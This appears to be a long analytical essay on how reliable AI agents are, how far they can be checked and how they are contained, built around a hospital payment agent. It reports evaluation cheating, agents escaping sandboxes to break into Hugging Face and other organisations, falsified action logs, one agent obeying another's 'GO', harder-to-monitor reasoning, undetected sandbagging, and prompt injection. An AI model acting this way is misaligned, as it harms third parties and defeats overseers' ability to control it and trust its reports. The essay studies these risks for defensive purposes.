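The 80% horizons METR measured are shorter than the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, but METR measured 27 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, the formula predicts at least 5.2 hours, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes.

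The gap widens at higher success rates. A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through the two values for Mythos Preview, puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes, compared with 14 under the constant-risk formula. For Opus 4.5, the curve gives about seven seconds and the formula gives four minutes. None of these estimates is reliable enough to plan around, because they all extrapolate well beyond the success rates METR publishes. High-stakes use, however, depends on success rates in that range. If an invoice takes a clerk five minutes and the agent handles it as Mythos Preview handles software tasks, the constant-risk formula implies about 36 errors in 10,000 invoices and the fitted curve about 116. If each error loses $500 and each review costs $5, review breaks even at 100 errors in 10,000, so dropping it would save the hospital money under the constant-risk formula but lose money under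 the fitted curve.

The 50% values are also uncertain. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the set. When METR tested Mythos Preview, it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. It has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the full title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Extrapolating from the longest horizons to a 99% success rate therefore means applying a doubtful formula to an uncertain estimate.

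### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord has given up the constant-risk model. According to Zhao, he concluded in 2026 that agents' risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on, after Hamilton fitted curves to the data and found that they implied a falling risk for both agents and people. If so, an agent that gets through the first hour of a job without failing would be less likely to fail in the second.

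Zhao shows that the horizon curve can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If half of an agent's tasks were easy, with a 1% risk of failure per hour, and half were hard, with a 50% risk, the agent would fail on about 26% of all tasks in the first hour, 17% of the remainder in the second and 11% of what was left in the third. The overall failure rate falls because the hard tasks tend to fail early, even though the risk within each task never changes. A mixture like this can produce the fitted curve whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter or less of the 50% horizon, as it is for both Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

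In Zhao's model, if the risk of failure were constant or falling within tasks, the horizon for four successes in a row would be at least four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This suggests that either the risk rises during a task or human time is a loose measure of difficulty. Zhao's own analysis of five leading models also counts against a falling risk on METR's older task set, but on the newer set the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require experiments that test the same task at several lengths.

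Whether the risk rises or falls as a job goes on would affect how people supervise long jobs. A hospital or utility can reduce a rising risk by splitting the job into short runs with a check between them, but if the risk falls over time, every restart puts the agent back into its most dangerous stage.

### Does reliability follow capability?

Rabanser and colleagues think that reliability needs work of its own. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could always claim full confidence. But they argue that agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that until they reach it, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that people can learn to avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

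The tracker's six most accurate agents are also its six most reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy and reliability are separate. But two agents that succeed on about half their tasks have reliability scores of 0.80 and 0.73, which supports that idea.

Some of the link between accuracy and reliability is built into the metrics. The predictability score is the Brier score, and an agent that always claims certainty gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. So when an overconfident agent gets more answers right, its reliability score automatically rises. The comparison of growth rates is also weak, because reliability scores start high. The agent that fails five tasks in six has the lowest score on the tracker, 0.69, which leaves better agents little room to score higher.

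The choice of equal weights also affects the results. The agent with the highest overall score isn't the most accurate or the best at following rules, and a hospital that cared mainly about wrong payments would rank the agents differently. The team concedes that its metrics and weights are partly subjective and invites alternatives, but says it settled the list of metrics before running the experiments so that it couldn't pick the ones that made progress look slow. It also acknowledges that using a single software setup for each benchmark is a limitation.

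How fast reliability will improve is harder to settle. In the post on their preprint, Rabanser and colleagues reject a straight-line projection, which would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. They also think high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being an issue, and that language-model agents aren't on track to get there.

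Each tenfold cut in failures can be as hard as the last and still come quickly. Under the constant-risk model, cutting the failure rate on a short task to a tenth requires a tenfold increase in the time horizon. That is 3.3 doublings, which would take about a year at the current pace and about two at the older one. If METR's trend applied to invoices, an agent that processed 99% of them correctly could reach 99.9% in about a year and 99.999% in about three.

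There are good reasons to doubt that METR's trend applies to high-stakes work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and very few tasks penalize mistakes. High-stakes work differs most on the last point. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The trend itself may also slow. A forum post also called *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing spending.

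Some parts of reliability probably improve with capability, while others don't. Compliance and calibration have improved together with accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for them deliberately, though outsiders can't confirm it. Consistency and discrimination have improved little. They might improve quickly if a developer targeted them explicitly, but for now a hospital can't count on its payment agent to send the clerk the invoices it is about to get wrong.

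## How well people, software and other models can check an agent

Agents are still poor at finding their own errors, so a hospital that wants to stop reading every invoice needs another way to find those errors. The table ranks five kinds of check roughly by how much they depend on the checker's attention and judgement, from least to most.

| Check | What a pass establishes | High-stakes tasks that admit it |
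|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The program meets its written specification on every input the specification covers | Payment limits, an infusion pump's maximum rate, interlocks on switches |
| Executable tests | The program gave the right result in the cases that ran | Billing software, grid settings tried in a simulator |
| Comparison with a known answer | The agent was right on these cases and probably errs about as often on similar ones | Old invoices, scans with a later biopsy result |
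| Review by another model | A second model found nothing wrong | Almost anything in writing |
| Human review | A person found nothing wrong, or didn't look closely | Almost anything, while there are enough reviewers |

A specialist with an hour to review an agent's work may catch errors that a model misses, and a suite of three tests establishes less than a review by either. In general, though, the strongest checks apply to the fewest tasks, which is a problem for high-stakes use.

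### What a proof covers

In a machine-checked proof, a small program verifies each step by fixed logical rules. Checking the proof is routine even if finding it was very hard, so it doesn't matter who found it. If an agent rewrites a bank's payment software and supplies a valid proof that no sequence of requests can exceed the daily limit, the bank doesn't need to trust the agent or see millions of trials without a failure, because the proof covers every sequence.

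A proof covers only what the specification describes. Suppose someone proves that an insulin-dosing program never exceeds a maximum calculated from the patient's weight and kidney function. The program can still give a lethal dose to a patient whose recorded weight is wrong or who skipped dinner. A trading program can provably keep its position under $1 million at the last quoted price, but in a crash nobody may buy at that price. A proof that a switching plan overloads no power line assumes that the operator's diagram correctly shows which breakers are closed.

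In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose including the AI system's surroundings in the proof. Their approach combines a world model (a mathematical description of what the system's actions do), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic. They argue that AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as the high safety standards critical infrastructure already has to meet, because such systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. They would require developers to prove safety above some level of risk or capability. They also think that systems with such guarantees could remain competitive with systems without them.

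Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and that people can model the physical world only approximately. He adds that a buyer couldn't confirm a guarantee about a physical system without continuing to inspect it. Suppose, for example, that a proof limits the chance of a fatal dose to one in a million, provided the model of the patient is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the overall limit rises to about one in a hundred, because the proof gives no limit when the model is wrong.

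The objection seems decisive for now for bodies and markets, but it is much weaker for a bank's ledger, because the software largely defines what it has to describe. Power grids are in between, because engineers know the physics of power flow well but know less about the state of every breaker or what customers will do next.

### Tests and known answers

People can use executable tests without understanding how the whole system works. A programmer runs the code on chosen inputs, or an engineer tries a new setting on a simulated grid, and compares the result with what should happen. But the tests can miss errors if the cases are poorly chosen. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can misread the task the same way in both, and then every test passes even though the code is wrong.

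People can check an agent's work against known answers even when nobody can write a test for the task, such as reading a scan. The usefulness of this check depends heavily on how soon the answer is available. A supplier's monthly statement reveals a wrong payment within weeks, and a biopsy can settle whether a scan showed cancer. For many treatments, people never get the answer, because nobody learns how the same patient would have done on another dose.

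### When the agent and its checker share a blind spot

For everything else, the cheapest check is a second model. OpenAI monitors its own models this way for unauthorised or destructive actions, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring needs extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored. If checking invoices needs a similar share, price won't be the obstacle.

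The obstacle is common-mode failure. Suppose the payment agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, and the checker misses 5% of errors. If the checker's misses have nothing to do with what caused the errors, the share of wrong payments that get through is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 10 in 10,000. Now suppose that half of the agent's errors are blind spots that the checker shares. It misses all of those and 5% of the rest:

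0.02 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.0105

About 105 wrong payments in 10,000 now get through. If the checker shares the blind spot behind just one in 19 of the agent's errors, twice as many errors get through as would if the checker's misses were unrelated to the agent's blind spots.

With each loss capped at $25,000, the hospital needs an error rate below one in 5,000. Two independent checkers would reduce it to one in 20,000. But if both share the agent's blind spots, about 100 errors in 10,000 still get through, and adding more such checkers makes almost no difference. The hospital might not notice this if it tests the checker by planting errors that a clerk thought of. Because the clerk didn't think to plant errors from the shared blind spots, the hospital may well find a 5% miss rate and conclude that only 10 errors get through.

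Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

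The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of an agent's errors that a checker would miss. If a checker works out every answer for itself and is wrong on half of the questions that the agent gets wrong, it would approve about 30% of the agent's wrong answers because it had reached the same ones. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model to mark the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too.

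Newer models still seem to make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because weaker models can also outvote the best one.

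Checking an agent's work is more open-ended than answering these exam questions, and peer review is a closer comparison. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. In a survey afterward, 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught.

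A good checker therefore differs from the agent. A rule at the bank, a lookup in the order database, or a person who actually checks adds more protection than another language model.

### What human reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and showed them suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell even among the most experienced, from 82% to 46%.

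In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Working alone, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Advice from a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray the biased model had relied on recovered only 2.3 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

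In both experiments the clinicians saw the machine's answer before settling on their own, and its errors carried over into their answers. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first doesn't err independently of it. Asking reviewers to record their own answer first should help, but then the hospital saves no labour. The mammogram suggestions were also wrong far more often than a good agent's would be, so the radiologists had more reason to be on guard than the clerk who had seen 4,000 correct payments in a row.

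The volume of work that AI produces makes checking even harder. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study estimated AI's effect by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same.

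The company reached its goal after ten months, and by then about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half.

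The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, and developers followed AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features. This could mean that the AI reviewers did the job well, or that human comments had never caught many serious faults. He and colleagues read it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The data also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI. Still, human review shrank there without anyone having to decide that it should, because work arrived faster than people could read it. A hospital where people are meant to approve every dose could drift the same way.

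### Why a good conduct record proves less than correct output

If the storekeeper received 1,000 boxes and the agent paid for 1,000, the payment is correct whatever the agent intended. Containment is harder to check because it depends on whether the agent will stay within its permissions in new situations. Testers have to infer this from how the agent behaves in tests, and the inference fails if the agent recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

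Cheating can make even a test of ability unreliable. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

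| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It adds that how much a model cheats can depend on the wording of prompts and task instructions.

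METR also saw the model reason about the fact that it was in an evaluation. Oddly, it took some comfort from the bad behaviour, since OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would catch worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. One incident that OpenAI reported involved an attempt to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. A clean conduct record is therefore ambiguous in a way that a run of correct payments isn't. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says that this changed none of its conclusions.)

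Tests can also omit the situations that matter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that no test before deployment had captured. OpenAI paused access, built tests from those failures, and began to monitor whole runs instead of single actions.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

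Monitors can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, as well as its actions. If a model writes "I'll split this bill to get under the limit", a monitor can detect the plan before the bank receives anything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

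Chain-of-thought monitoring is less reliable for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Forkast reports control scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

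OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It also says that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is good news if the monitors worked equally well on both models. But if the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, there could be fewer of them partly because Astra's chain of thought contained less information.

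More capable models may write better tests and find more proofs, but at least one was harder to read, so capability doesn't improve every kind of check.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It begins with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the payment agent, the main claim might be that the hospital will lose no more than $100,000 in a day and, on average, less than review would cost. A proof about the bank's software supports the daily limit, and an access test shows that the agent can't change it. The 15,000 old invoices without an error support the claim about average losses. The case would also need an argument that next month's invoices will resemble the old ones, and a critic should probably examine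 that argument first.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer can make that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: the system is unable to cause one, outside controls would prevent it, the system is trustworthy although it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The bank's limit is an argument from control. Arguments from inability stop holding as models improve. Arguments from trustworthiness depend on tests of behaviour and on readable reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra have made both kinds of evidence less reliable.

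In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask developers to:

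- stop rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and penalise attempts to do so
- track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block a run
- keep the chain of thought hidden from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach models to disguise it
- have models attack the sandboxes that confine them, to find the gaps
- store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them
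- monitor runs live and pause them automatically before they do harm

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The people in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. A run would also pause if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

The managers with the veto would still work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. OpenAI has since brought in four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than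 the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. A hospital could cite a developer's safety case as background, but it would have to make its own case for an agent that handles invoices or insulin, because the developer knows nothing about the hospital's suppliers, patients or bank.

### Which tasks become checkable first

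Trust gaps should close first for tasks whose rules people can write down completely, such as keeping a payment within a limit or preventing two switches from closing together. Software with good tests should come soon after, followed by payments that a supplier's statement later confirms. Grid settings that an engineer can try in a simulator are a little harder, because someone must also check the simulator against the real grid. Reading scans takes longer still, because the answers arrive slowly and sometimes only for patients a doctor already suspected were ill. Choosing a treatment, judging an investment and restoring a grid after a blackout are likely to come last.

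People can move some tasks up this order without waiting for better models. The hospital's hardest invoices to check were those with a photograph of a crumpled delivery slip. If the hospital required suppliers to send signed electronic delivery records and had the storekeeper scan each box on arrival, a simple program could compare the two counts with the invoice. Most dosing decisions have no similar fix, because the missing fact is how the patient's body will respond.

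## Containment: what tests and the incidents of 2026 show

Checking that a payment was correct doesn't show what else the agent did while making it, such as opening patient files it had no reason to access.

Agents act outside their intended limits for three main reasons. Someone may have set the limits wrongly, for example by connecting a test agent to the hospital's live bank account. An outsider may have manipulated the agent, perhaps with an instruction hidden in an invoice. Or the agent may pursue its assigned task by forbidden means, such as splitting a bill to get under the payment limit. Several of the 2026 incidents had more than one of these causes.

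### The July attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July, when OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents instead set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and took limited internal data and four private code repositories. On 19 July agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

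Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI adds that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

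Within hours the agents had worked out the hidden strings by cheating. But they assumed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

This was mostly a case of agents pursuing a task by forbidden means, but they also influenced one another. One agent held back because the next step would harm real infrastructure without permission. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. But individual refusals were a weak barrier because about 700 of 1,200 agents joined in.

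Agents also falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, always on a small scale. The investigators' counts are approximate because they had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on help from AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the agents got online again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July, after a separate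 alert on 19 July.

OpenAI has since shut down the model that drove the attack and locked away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It moved risky work into stricter isolation and now monitors the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools in training or testing. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved those monitors with hindsight, and GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's.

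### Anthropic's three breached organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest in April, three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open. The three models differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real.

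| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software, and more of one security company's infrastructure | Reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation |
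| An internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped without prompting |

Anthropic thinks this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that they do. It also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how the models got online, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued. In a later assessment, Anthropic itself writes of misalignment and admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of anything so severe.

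Ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem. Breaches occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, an audit of 1,000 runs would find no breaches 96% of the time, and testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Recreating the dangerous conditions is much more efficient, and Anthropic now tests its models on a deliberately misconfigured task that has no permitted solution.

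Nobody noticed the breaches at the time, including the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. The earliest went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026).

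### Government websites and the September pause

The trouble at OpenAI started with office work. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, without success, to get around the restriction. A hospital's payment agent, which has no instructions to hack anything, is in much the same position when it can't open a delivery note.

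OpenAI also disclosed cases from the summer in which its agents had only been looking up information on US government websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), agents found developer keys at the Department of Education and posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. They obtained no non-public information. The AI evaluator Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

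A case involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, became public in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an OpenAI agent had entered the government's national health system but compromised no sensitive information, according to Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, the monitoring worked but people intervened too late, even after the July incident two months earlier. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its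 latest models, its second pause in three months. It also reportedly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, resuming training with internet access blocked, but did not announce this until 23 October. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that OpenAI counts 11 days from the start of the pause, while California counts five.

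OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. In a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

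OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and is still searching about 50 petabytes of data for more, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested these claims, and 80 losses of control would not mean 80 successful attacks. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematic neglect and argues that every large developer faces the same risks. The Decoder reports that METR has separately documented 44 incidents across the major developers. None of these totals includes the number of runs without an incident, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate or rank the companies.

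### What the British tests measure

In cyber tests with live internet access, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain those actions.

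In a later, fully simulated test, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Completed attacks are what matter to a target's owner, but these rates don't necessarily mean Astra is more willing to break the rules, because a model must both attempt an attack and have the skill to complete it. If both models had attempted such attacks in 40% of runs, for example, success rates of 73% for Astra and just under 16% for Sol would produce these results. A difference in skill would also fit OpenAI's finding that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol.

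The testers had switched off safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic use in their products, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how much such safeguards matter. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

Tests with safeguards off therefore probably overstate the danger from an ordinary product by a wide margin. But the hundredfold reduction is OpenAI's own figure from one benchmark, and the company says only that the tendency "can" fall that far. If the same reduction applied to the institute's simulation, Astra would still complete an out-of-scope attack in about one run in 340. Processing invoices gives an agent much less occasion to attack than a hacking test does, so that rate isn't a forecast for the hospital.

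Safeguards also help only where someone has turned them on. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors in July but wasn't running them on the tests that went wrong. A hospital that builds its own payment agent on the same model doesn't automatically get the ChatGPT set-up that produced the hundredfold reduction.

### Manipulation by outsiders

None of the large incidents of 2026 began with a prompt injection. The risk remains for a hospital whose payment agent reads documents from strangers all day, because some of those strangers want to defraud the hospital.

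A language model receives its owner's instructions and the text of an invoice as one stream of words. Developers train it to obey the instructions and treat the invoice as information, but nothing in the model strictly separates them, so it can mistake text in the invoice for an instruction. The agent that accepted "GO" from another agent made the same kind of mistake, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

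Developers have made attacks much harder but haven't stopped them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an attacker who adapted to its defences succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser, which it said was still a meaningful risk. A month earlier, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported breaking most of the 12 published defences they attacked more than 90% of the time, although most of those defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. These results show how much a measured rate depends on the attacker's effort, but they don't give today's rate because developers have since replaced the models tested.

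A low rate also protects less than it seems to, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A thief can send 100 invoices for almost nothing, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The hospital should therefore assume that some malicious instruction will eventually work, and limit what that instruction can achieve.

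One way is to divide the job between a model and ordinary software. The model reads the invoice and can fill in only a supplier number, an order number and an amount. The software then looks up the supplier's bank account in the hospital's own records. A hidden instruction in the invoice might still change the amount, but it can't send the money to a thief's account, because the model has no field for entering a bank account.

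### Limits that don't depend on good conduct

Several other limits work in the same way, whether the agent has made a mistake, fallen for a trick or started cheating.

| Limit | How it applies to the payment agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | It can read invoices and request payments, but can't add suppliers or open patient records | Misuse of the access it does need |
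| Spending cap | The bank refuses anything that would take the day's total past $100,000 | Smaller losses, repeated until someone notices |
| Separate approval | A member of staff telephones the supplier before approving a new account | Staff who approve without checking |
| Isolated network | Its computer can connect only to the invoice store and the bank | Flaws in those two connections |
| Reversible transactions | The bank holds first payments to a new account for 48 hours | Errors that nobody spots in time |

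The incidents show how to set these limits well. A daily cap limits the total loss only if someone is watching:

maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

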